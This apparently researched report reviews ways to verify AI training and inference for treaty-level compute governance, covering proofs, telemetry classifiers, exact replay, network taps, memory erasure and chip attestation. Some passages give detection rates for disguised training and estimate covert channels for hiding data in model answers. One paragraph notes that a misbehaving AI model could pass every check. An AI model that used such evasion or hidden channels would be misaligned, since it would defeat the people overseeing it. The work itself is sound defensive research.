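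Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by having the verifier choose which segments to check after each pass through the data, so that the developer can delete the checkpoints that aren't needed. In their experiments, this cut the space required by a factor of 5 to 17. It also lets the developer see the choices during training, which is the weakness described above. They suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer cannot use earlier choices to predict later ones. But once the other checkpoints are deleted, an auditor who becomes suspicious a year later cannot repeat the training that started from them.

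### Why honest repeats do not match exactly

Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 and get either 100 or 101. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

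Different models of AI chip divide large calculations among their processors differently, so they add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. Because training feeds each result into the next step, these differences grow. Two honest runs with the same data and seed therefore produce increasingly different weights if they use different types of chip.

Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance for such differences by repeating segments of the verifier's own honest training. This worked for two of their networks without rejecting any honest run. The third was an image classifier whose calculations did not repeat exactly even on the same GPU, and its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the verifier would accept a result off by most of the distance the weights had moved.

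*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) instead tries to remove the differences. Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round after every layer, which gets rid of most discrepancies. Occasionally, though, two chips produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, such as 2.4999 and 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

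This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image model with 23 million parameters and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 20% to 40% longer for the developer and 30% to 70% longer for the auditor. For GPT-2, the rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes per step for saving the weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

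An exact match is useful in a dispute. The two parties can compare hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, about 14 comparisons identify the segment where the hashes first differ, and a judge needs to rerun only that segment.

A dishonest developer could choose rounding directions to select among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to plant a backdoor of the developer's choice, but they leave a full answer to later work, along with distributed training. Frontier models are trained this way, on thousands of chips that constantly add up one another's results.

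If the verifier uses the same type of chip as the developer, fixing the order of operations in software may be enough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Larger runs also split individual layers across chips, and the deterministic settings available for this reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. A faster method for that case has been designed but not implemented.

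### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep its data and weights secret. The developer produces a file showing that certain training steps, applied to data and weights with the filed hashes, lead to new weights with another filed hash. The verifier can check this file in seconds or less without repeating the training.

To make the proof, the developer rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then issues random challenges, which a developer who committed to a false value has almost no chance of answering consistently. In practice, a hash function usually generates the challenges, so the two parties don't need to interact. The equations for matrix multiplication take fairly little computation to check, because each result is a long sum and there is an efficient way to check long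 sums. Other functions in the network must be checked against tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proving training takes so much computation and memory. AI chips are fast because they work with short, approximate numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic, often on numbers 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one small fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the proving software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time.

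The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training is harder to prove than inference because it is much longer and each step depends on the one before. It credits Garg and colleagues with first formulating the problem. They worked with logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. *zkDL* (2023) extended such proofs to networks with millions of parameters. A later system, Kaizen, can combine the proofs of many steps into one whose size does not grow with the length of the run, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025).

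For language models with billions of parameters, researchers have concentrated on LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and VeriLoRA, a system that Xia and colleagues review, both use this approach. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained.

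| System | What the developer proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full training step | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One full training step | About 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a text | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |

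The times come from different hardware and security settings, so they are not directly comparable. Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning job of 10,000 steps on one GPU would take 29 days, which a company might accept for an important model.

If proving a pre-training run of 10^26 FLOP also took a thousand times as much compute as the run itself, the proof would need 29 million H100s for 100 days, more than all the frontier AI chips in the world. The overhead would probably be higher still, because full training changes every weight and LoRA changes only a few. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker's group of about 500,000 times for training.

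Liang and colleagues prove how a model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot tune the model to the auditor's text. The time needed for the proof does not depend on the length of training, although the times in the table cover only the model's main operations. This method could help enforce a rule about what a model can do, but not a limit on training compute or a ban on certain data, since a model that broke either rule could still get the declared score.

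*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware. It lists cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that a treaty would need most and that are least mature.

### A cheaper design, mostly on paper

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the enormous overhead comes from how researchers have approached the problem, and that a different approach could prove frontier pre-training with acceptable overhead. In their design, published in June 2026, the developer files hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of one training step. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and devices on the network cables hash the traffic between servers. Without the traffic hashes, a developer could make up a consistent set of hashes for a calculation that never took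 place.

The auditor then selects a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that the selected numbers fit the filed hashes, the network traffic and the rules of arithmetic. Most of the saving comes from doing the heavy calculation outside the proof and proving only the checks. If 1% of a result is wrong and the auditor samples 4,605 numbers from it, the chance of missing every error is 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20, by the same formula as for segments.

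Earlier systems convert a model to exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The new design would prove the chips' own arithmetic, including the rounding. Each multiplication and addition then takes about 90 small equations, and one complete training step of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 2.6 × 10^13. The proposal assumes that 1,024 GPUs can prove 10^9 equations per second, so proving that step would take around seven hours. Proving 300 complete steps would take three months, so most challenges would have to cover only part of a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a suitable mixture of full-step and partial-step challenges to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget and to slow training by roughly 2% to 10%.

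Only a few pieces of this have been run:

| Part of the design | State in the June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Repeating a step exactly | Overhead reported for 7 billion parameters on eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results during training | A slowdown of 1.6% to 3.3% with a simple version; lower figures are estimates |
| Network device that hashes at 400 gigabits per second, with an open design | To be built |
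| Matching network traffic to the numbers in the calculation | Unsolved, with three candidate methods |
| Proof of a full training step in the chips' own arithmetic | Never demonstrated for a language model |
| Costs at 405 billion parameters | Estimated |

The most serious gap is the missing proof, which would have to cover backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how each weight should change. Existing systems have proved backpropagation only in converted arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the missing proof the riskiest of their thirteen open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Their first goal is a proof for a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the one in their cost estimates.

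The design also excludes training runs spread over several sites, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixture-of-experts models, so even a complete version of the first design would not cover them.

### Does any scheme cover reinforcement learning?

None of these schemes can yet verify a large reinforcement learning run. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit finds it "not obvious" how to extend advance commitments to it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning among their open problems. The proofs by Liang and colleagues would work on a model trained with reinforcement learning, but only because they give no information about how any model was trained.

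The main difficulty is that the training data consists of the model's own attempts at tasks, so it does not exist when the run begins. Each round of attempts depends on weights that the previous round changed. A developer can file a hash of each round before using it, which makes later alterations detectable. But the developer also generates the attempts, and could discard inconvenient ones or copy some from a forbidden model before filing the hash.

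To rule this out, the verifier would have to confirm that the attempts came from the declared weights, that the declared grader scored them, and that the weights then changed accordingly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seed behind every attempt, so that someone can regenerate it. That requires repeating inference exactly, which is a separate problem. They would start with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. If the grader is itself an AI model, the verifier also needs to know how that model was trained.

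Attempts that involve the outside world are even harder to check. If a model learns by searching the web or using other software, the verifier may get a different response when repeating the attempt a month later. The verifier then has to accept the developer's record of the response, unless an independent party recorded it at the time.

Developers could start keeping the evidence before anyone has worked out how to check it. They could file hashes of the attempts, scores, grader and checkpoints during a run, which requires no new cryptography. Nobody can reconstruct those commitments after the run ends.

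## Can an inspector confirm what declared chips are running?

A training transcript covers only the run it describes. An inspector at a declared data centre also needs to know whether the chips are currently training, which model they are running, what enters and leaves the building, and what else is in the machines' memory. Separate methods exist for each, and researchers have tested some far more than others.

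### Telling training from inference

A model makes one forward pass through its layers to choose the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. A token therefore takes roughly three times as much energy in training as in inference. An operator can spread the extra work over time but cannot train the model without it.

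*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that looks for such differences. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, taken once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic into and out of the chip. None of them reveals the weights or the data. The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a stretch of readings looks like training.

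The readings came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on 30-second stretches from runs left out of the data used to build it. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else as training. It was right more than 99% of the time on undisguised work on a type of GPU left out of that data.

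A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is high for a large site. If 100,000 chips were all running inference as declared, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,100 of them at each check. A regulator can set a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, but will then miss more training.

In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training as something else. Over five rounds, they designed disguises to evade the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on them. Once the classifier had been trained on a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. To estimate how well it would detect a new one, they left each of the 20 kinds of disguise out of its training data in turn.

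| Disguised training | Caught when the classifier had not seen that kind |
|---|---|
| Spread over several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |
| Average, leaving out disguises built with the classifier's help | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 kinds | 92.2% |
| The hardest kind, designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings | 43% |

A regulator would therefore want to keep its current classifier secret. Secrecy may be awkward between rival states, since each will want to examine whatever the other installs.

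The largest tests used eight GPUs, whereas frontier training runs use thousands. Rahman and Tajdari also list no reinforcement learning runs among their tests. Many of the chips in such a run do inference, so the classifier could label them all correctly without revealing that their outputs were being used for training.

All of this relies on readings from the operator's own software, which could fabricate them or replay old ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids this problem by using a sensor that belongs to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped the sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97%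 accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen them before, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so it may work less well against a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At the upper end, an operator would need about three times as many chips to train at normal speed, which a determined government might well accept.

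Someone has to install and guard the sensor, and so far it has worked on one chip. A fast sensor could also collect too much, because other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover a model's structure and weights. A slower sensor might be safer and still work, since most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second and accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

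### Is it the declared model?

If the classifier correctly identifies inference, the verifier still has to find out which model the chips are running. The obvious check is to repeat some of the work. The prover keeps a record of prompts and answers, the verifier picks some at random, and a trusted computer runs the declared weights on the same prompts. As with training segments, the number of samples needed depends on the share of false records, not on the size of the site.

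A verifier can often process an answer's tokens three to five times as fast as the model generated them. The model has to generate one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can feed it through the model in a single pass.

Rounding complicates the comparison, as it does for training. In inference, the order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on how many requests the server is handling at once, which changes from moment to moment. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B, with deliberate randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs.

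The verifier therefore has to tolerate small deviations from the expected output. A dishonest prover might exploit this tolerance to save money by serving a compressed version of the declared model, or to hide information in the deviations.

Karvonen and colleagues reduce the tolerance by controlling the randomness. A model gives each possible token a score. A common method of choosing among them adds a random number to every score and picks the highest total. If the prover and the verifier generate the random numbers from the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments they agreed more than 98% of the time. When they disagree, the size of the gap shows how suspicious the disagreement is:

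gap = (total for the token the verifier expected) − (total for the token the prover reported)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected token has a total of 14.20 and the reported one has 14.19. Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.01. If the reported token had only 11.20, the gap would be 3.00, and rounding would be an implausible explanation. The test caps very large gaps so that a few odd cases do not dominate the average, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with what honest servers produce.

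Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, testing nine set-ups per model with about a million output tokens per set-up. The method detected a model with weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory of the text so far, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A completely different model should be easier to detect than any of these changes.

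The hardest case was the 30-billion-parameter model when the verifier had to allow for honest servers of several types. In that case, the test did not reliably detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, where temperature sets how random the model's choices are. It reliably detected the increase when the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover.

A second version of the test needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The prover records a small fingerprint of the model's internal values while it runs, and the verifier compares it with its own. A match shows that the text passed through the declared model, but not that the model generated it, because a prover could produce the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards. Both versions require the weights, so the verifier has to run them somewhere the developer considers safe.

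How much could a cheat do within the remaining tolerance? Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, start from an estimate that each token could still carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about two and a third days by hiding it in ordinary answers. This worst case assumes that the prover runs the site at full capacity and controls every answer. Even so, a tolerance that looks small for one answer can be far too large for a whole data centre.

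### Repeating inference exactly

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this tolerance is unnecessary. The rounding looks random only because the verifier does not know the conditions under which the calculation ran. Under the same conditions, repeated runs on unmodified versions of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, gave bit-for-bit identical results. The tests covered versions of Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, including some mixture-of-experts models.

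Some models compressed to whole-number weights were exceptions. Some of the software for these models lets parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish, and that order varies between runs. Qwen 3 8B gave identical results on repeated runs with one piece of decompression software but not with another.

For an exact repeat, the prover has to record:

- the type of chip
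- the exact weights, in the compressed form in which they ran
- how the model was split across chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the number of requests in each batch, meaning the group that the server processed together.

Only the last item changes while the server is running, and it adds one number to the log for each step. If a server handles new prompts and continuing answers in the same batch, the log must also identify each as a prompt or an answer and record its length.

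*Signed but Steerable* (2026) supports the main finding with tests on different software, which turns text into numbers for search. Repeated runs were identical, but changing the batch size changed the results. With one compressed format, results also depended on the other inputs in the batch. Cankaya never saw this in language models, but with such a format the verifier would need the whole batch, not just its size.

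The verifier does not need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia A100, H100, L40 or L40S. For one type of layer in Qwen3-4B, the program's results matched those of all four chips exactly. For the more complicated attention layers, it matched all 71 million intermediate values on a 4,000-token sequence. Cankaya also validated a complete pass through the model's 36 blocks.

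Imitating a GPU in this way is slow, but the verifier needs to repeat only a sample of exchanges. A sample of 3,200 would give a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreports one exchange in a thousand. If each exchange is 6,000 tokens long and the model uses 100 billion weights per token, repeating the sample takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which three large server processors could do in a day. Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to make the job at least ten times slower. At ten times slower, finishing in a day would take about 30 processors.

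If a verifier can repeat a computation exactly, rounding differences can also reveal undeclared work. If an operator declares eight requests in a batch but the server processes nine, the extra one can change the rounding in the other eight answers. This check can miss the extra request, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results, and batch size stopped affecting how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek has built software for its V4 model that gives the same result at any batch size, which makes answers easier to check but prevents a verifier from detecting an extra request through rounding.

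The demonstration covers only inference on Nvidia chips, and the imitation program does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use. For some short texts on the H100's generation of chips, Nvidia's software uses private routines that the program cannot imitate. Training is harder because the backward pass more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but DeepSeek already uses alternatives with a fixed order.

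A prover could also avoid rounding differences by calculating with whole numbers, whose sums are the same in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on a CPU and a GPU. On a test image, its whole-number version of SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects, selected exactly the same pixels as the decimal version. A prover would have to convert its models to this format, and the published speeds are compared with the project's own slow baseline, not with ordinary inference software.

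### Is anything else going in or out?

Even exact recomputation covers only the work that the prover declares. But the results of a secret job are of little use until they reach someone outside, so Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring every cable that leaves the building.

They do this with network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. In the proposed version, a gateway handles all the traffic between the data centre and the outside world:

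1. The gateway overwrites any parts of a packet's header in which the sender could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
2. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
3. It sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the data itself for as long as the agreement requires.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes, and the prover has to put the matching data into a secure facility. Computers there confirm that the data fits the hashes and repeat the calculation that supposedly produced it.

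As with a training transcript, the prover is committed to the data before it learns which parts the verifier will check.

Neither side wants the other's electronics handling its data. The prover fears that the hashing device, which the verifier relies on, will leak secrets along with the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends, and the prover recomputes the hashes to check that the device is sending nothing else. The splitter is a piece of joined glass fibre with no electronics, so both sides can inspect it.

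Secrets could still leak through the timing of the hashes or subtle properties of the light, so the prover's own equipment receives the hashes and resends them at regular intervals. Because that equipment could alter the hashes, a second splitter after it lets the verifier's device compare what went in with what came out.

Even the random numbers used to overwrite the headers need this treatment, because whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chooses honestly.

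The design therefore does not need a chip that both sides trust. Each side must still trust its own equipment, and both must trust the physical security of the site. A hidden cable, a radio transmitter or a signal sent along the power line would bypass the gateway. Guards and inspectors have to rule those out, which is outside the proposal's scope.

Some information can also leak through the gateway. The largest leak is through the wording of answers, which can carry up to 40 million bits per second, though exact repetition could bring this close to zero. Faked hardware failures could leak far less. Cankaya and colleagues expect a site with 200,000 GPUs to have about 96 failures a day. The point at which an answer breaks off could convey 13 bits, so all the failures together would carry about 1,250 bits a day.

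The proposal would not block a secret job whose useful result is a single yes or no. It also does not limit hidden information coming in, since customers can send whatever they like. It makes results difficult to export but does not stop the secret calculation itself, so it works best against theft of weights and bulk output.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared in June 2026. A software simulation of it ran at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at the higher speed, but those devices were designed for settings where everyone trusts a single owner.

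### Proving that memory holds nothing else

A machine could pass all these checks while keeping an undeclared model in its memory for later use. A verifier can rule this out by making the prover overwrite all of that memory, which is called a proof of secure erasure. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* includes it as an optional check.

The verifier first needs to know how much data the machine can store. The verifier then fills all of that space with random data, which the machine cannot compress, and requests the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the machine still holds other, hidden data, it lacks room for some of the random data and will sometimes fail to return what was requested.

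If a server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory hides a 10-gigabyte file, it is missing 1% of the random data. Asking 300 questions then has about a 95% chance of exposing the file, by the same formula as for training segments. Smaller files take more questions to detect, but each question takes little effort.

The server might fetch the missing data from a neighbouring machine, so the verifier also times the answers. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while getting the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, around ten times as long. If the timing equipment cannot reliably measure such a small difference, inspectors can disconnect the server from its neighbours during the test.

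Cankaya estimates that wiping the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and that wiping solid-state drives would take hours. The servers cannot do other work during a wipe, so a verifier would probably save full wipes for particular occasions, such as when a group of chips first comes under monitoring. In a milder version, the verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces of data that the prover claims to have in memory, such as the declared weights. This confirms that the data is there but does not rule out the presence of other data.

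The idea is older than AI verification, and researchers have tested related methods on phones and single GPUs. But for AI servers, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can tell one server's memory from another's. Drives may also have spare capacity that nobody can erase. A successful wipe establishes what is in memory only at that moment, so the verifier still has to monitor whatever the prover loads next.

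### How the parts fit together

Cankaya's system overview is a working draft that combines these methods for use between rival states. It separates collecting evidence from judging it. Simple devices fingerprint everything as it happens, and more complicated computers examine random samples later.

In the draft, the AI chips are in groups of perhaps a few hundred, and every connection into or out of a group runs through a tap. When a customer's question enters one of these groups, the tap hashes all the traffic, including the question and its answer, without interpreting it. The prover stores the data and lists what each stretch of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.

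When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the prover sends the matching data to an audit room inside its own data centre. The room has no ordinary connection to the outside and contains at least three computer systems from different suppliers. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different system. Each system checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and determines whether the calculation followed the rules. Nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts agree.

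Repeating the calculation may require fast AI chips that nobody fully trusts. A small, secure computer therefore gives these chips only the inputs, then checks their answer against the one the prover reported. Because the chips never receive the prover's answer, a compromised chip cannot simply return it.

An audit can go wrong in three ways, and the draft treats them differently:

| What happens | How the draft treats it |
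|---|---|
| The prover cannot supply data that matches a hash | The prover has failed the challenge |
| The repeated calculation gives a different answer | Investigate, since the cause may be cheating, a false log or a fault |
| The computers in the audit room disagree | Release no verdict, and investigate |

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that proved a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model in 803 seconds on one A100. At that rate, one chip could make about 107 proofs a day and three could make more than 300, enough to notice if 1% of the work were false. But zkLLM proves a whole-number version of the calculation, and nobody has yet combined such proofs with an exact reproduction of a GPU's rounding.

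The system does not have to make cheating impossible. It assumes a prover who will cheat only if the chance of success is good enough, and it tries to ensure that:

chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

A prover that expects to gain a decisive advantage before anyone can respond may not be deterred. It could also rehearse an attack on a private copy of the equipment. Cankaya answers that the attack would have to beat every layer at once, every time the prover used it.

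### Objections to the combined design

Critics of the draft doubt that a whole data centre can run in an exactly repeatable way. One unpredictable component would prevent an exact repeat, and any software update might introduce one. If the monitored chips become slower or more awkward to use, developers will want to do their serious work elsewhere. For inference, Cankaya's experiments answer this fairly convincingly, because ordinary software already gave exactly repeatable results and the extra logging was minimal. The objection is stronger for training, where neither the experiments nor the imitation program apply.

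False alarms are a harder problem. Comparing hashes is nearly free of error, but deciding whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose takes judgement, and AI inspectors would do much of that work under the draft. Suppose they examine a million exchanges a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand. That would produce a thousand false alarms a day, and a cheater could hope that its violation would be mistaken for another. Cankaya recognises the danger and suggests measuring the usual causes of false alarms in advance and agreeing on steps for investigating the rest, but the draft does not specify those steps. Simpler rules would help, since checking whether a model is on an approved list takes no judgement.

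Training is also harder to tap, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. A tap around every few hundred chips would have to handle an enormous flow. Cankaya suggests either drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster or tapping random samples of the internal traffic. Amodo is still investigating whether simple glass splitters work at those speeds. A run spread over several data centres is even harder to verify, because the verifier must also confirm that whatever leaves one monitored site arrives at another and goes nowhere else.

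The threat might also come from the AI model itself. A model that misbehaves while doing permitted work can produce traffic that matches every hash and repeats exactly, because the calculation happened as declared. The draft is designed to catch dishonest companies and governments, so detecting a misbehaving model would be left to the software that reads the samples or to separate tests of the model.

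## Can chips be trusted to report on their own work?

Power sensors, repeated calculations and network taps provide evidence about a chip from the outside. A chip can also provide evidence about itself by signing a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded. Many recent processors, including Nvidia's H100, can already do this.

### How attestation works

1. During production, the manufacturer seals a secret key inside the chip. The chip can use the key to sign messages but has no way to reveal it. The manufacturer vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures.
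2. When it starts up, the chip hashes its firmware (the basic software that controls it) and then the program it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot pass off an old statement as a current one.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the hashes of software it has approved.

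A valid signature shows that a chip with a genuine key loaded the approved program. It doesn't show that the program stayed unchanged afterward, so attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of the processor that encrypts its memory and prevents even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. Someone still has to read the program and decide whether it does what it should, because a faulty program can also be hashed and attested.

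### Tying a test result to a set of weights

A hash commitment shows that a file of weights has not changed, but not how the model performed in a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link test results to a file of weights when the developer will not share the weights and the auditor will not share the questions.

Both parties first check the enclave's attestation, then encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, along with an attestation that binds the result to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log. An enclave that serves customers can then compare its weights with the log and stay offline if they differ. It can also attach a signed statement to each answer, linking the answer to the tested model. This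 would also catch honest mistakes, such as a company deploying the wrong version.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compressed its weights to 4 bits to fit the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

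| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU and was about 110 times slower. The enclave's protection caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of cores without an enclave were only about 10% faster. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

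The lower score came from testing a compressed copy of the model in the enclave. The design includes a step in which an enclave compresses the model and attests that the compressed file came from the original, but that does not prove that the two models behave alike. An auditor looking for a rare, dangerous ability would want to test the weights the company actually uses.

Attestation has to cover every chip a model runs on and the connections between them. For the largest models, that means many chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. Ansari, citing work from 2025, writes that Nvidia's enclaves did not yet support jobs on several GPUs, but that the company had suggested adding this in its next generation.

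### Building supervision into the hardware

An enclave can attest only to work that someone chooses to run inside it, so it cannot rule out a forbidden training run on neighbouring chips. Several proposals would therefore build supervision permanently into every powerful chip.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for the British research agency ARIA and describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A tamper-proof box would hold the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" that would monitor every instruction and all the data going in and out. This processor could count operations, hash the training data, and enforce a rule by halting the chip. If someone forced the box open, the device would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip.

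A guarantee processor could also help show what a chip did not do, by accounting for nearly all the operations it could have performed. But nobody has published a measurement of how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

Usage metering is a narrower idea. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which about 10,000 tiny security blocks spread across the chip each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the blocks stop the chip until a new signed licence arrives. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. If a regulator approved a run of 10^25 FLOP on 29,000 H100s, each chip would get an allowance of about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or ten days' work at the usual speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

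H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and power. Using these would be cheaper, but engineers designed them to find faults and their readings are accessible through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. Any such meter also measures only how much the chip was used, not what it was working on.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats FlexHEG as a concept and recommends working on simpler mechanisms in parallel. One is offline licensing, in which a chip without a current licence slows down, in one version to 1% of its normal speed. The other is a fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with other chips, so that nobody can assemble them into a larger cluster. Fixed sets may not stay effective for long, because companies have already trained models of up to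 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

### Where is the chip?

Location reporting needs less new hardware. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond:

greatest possible distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

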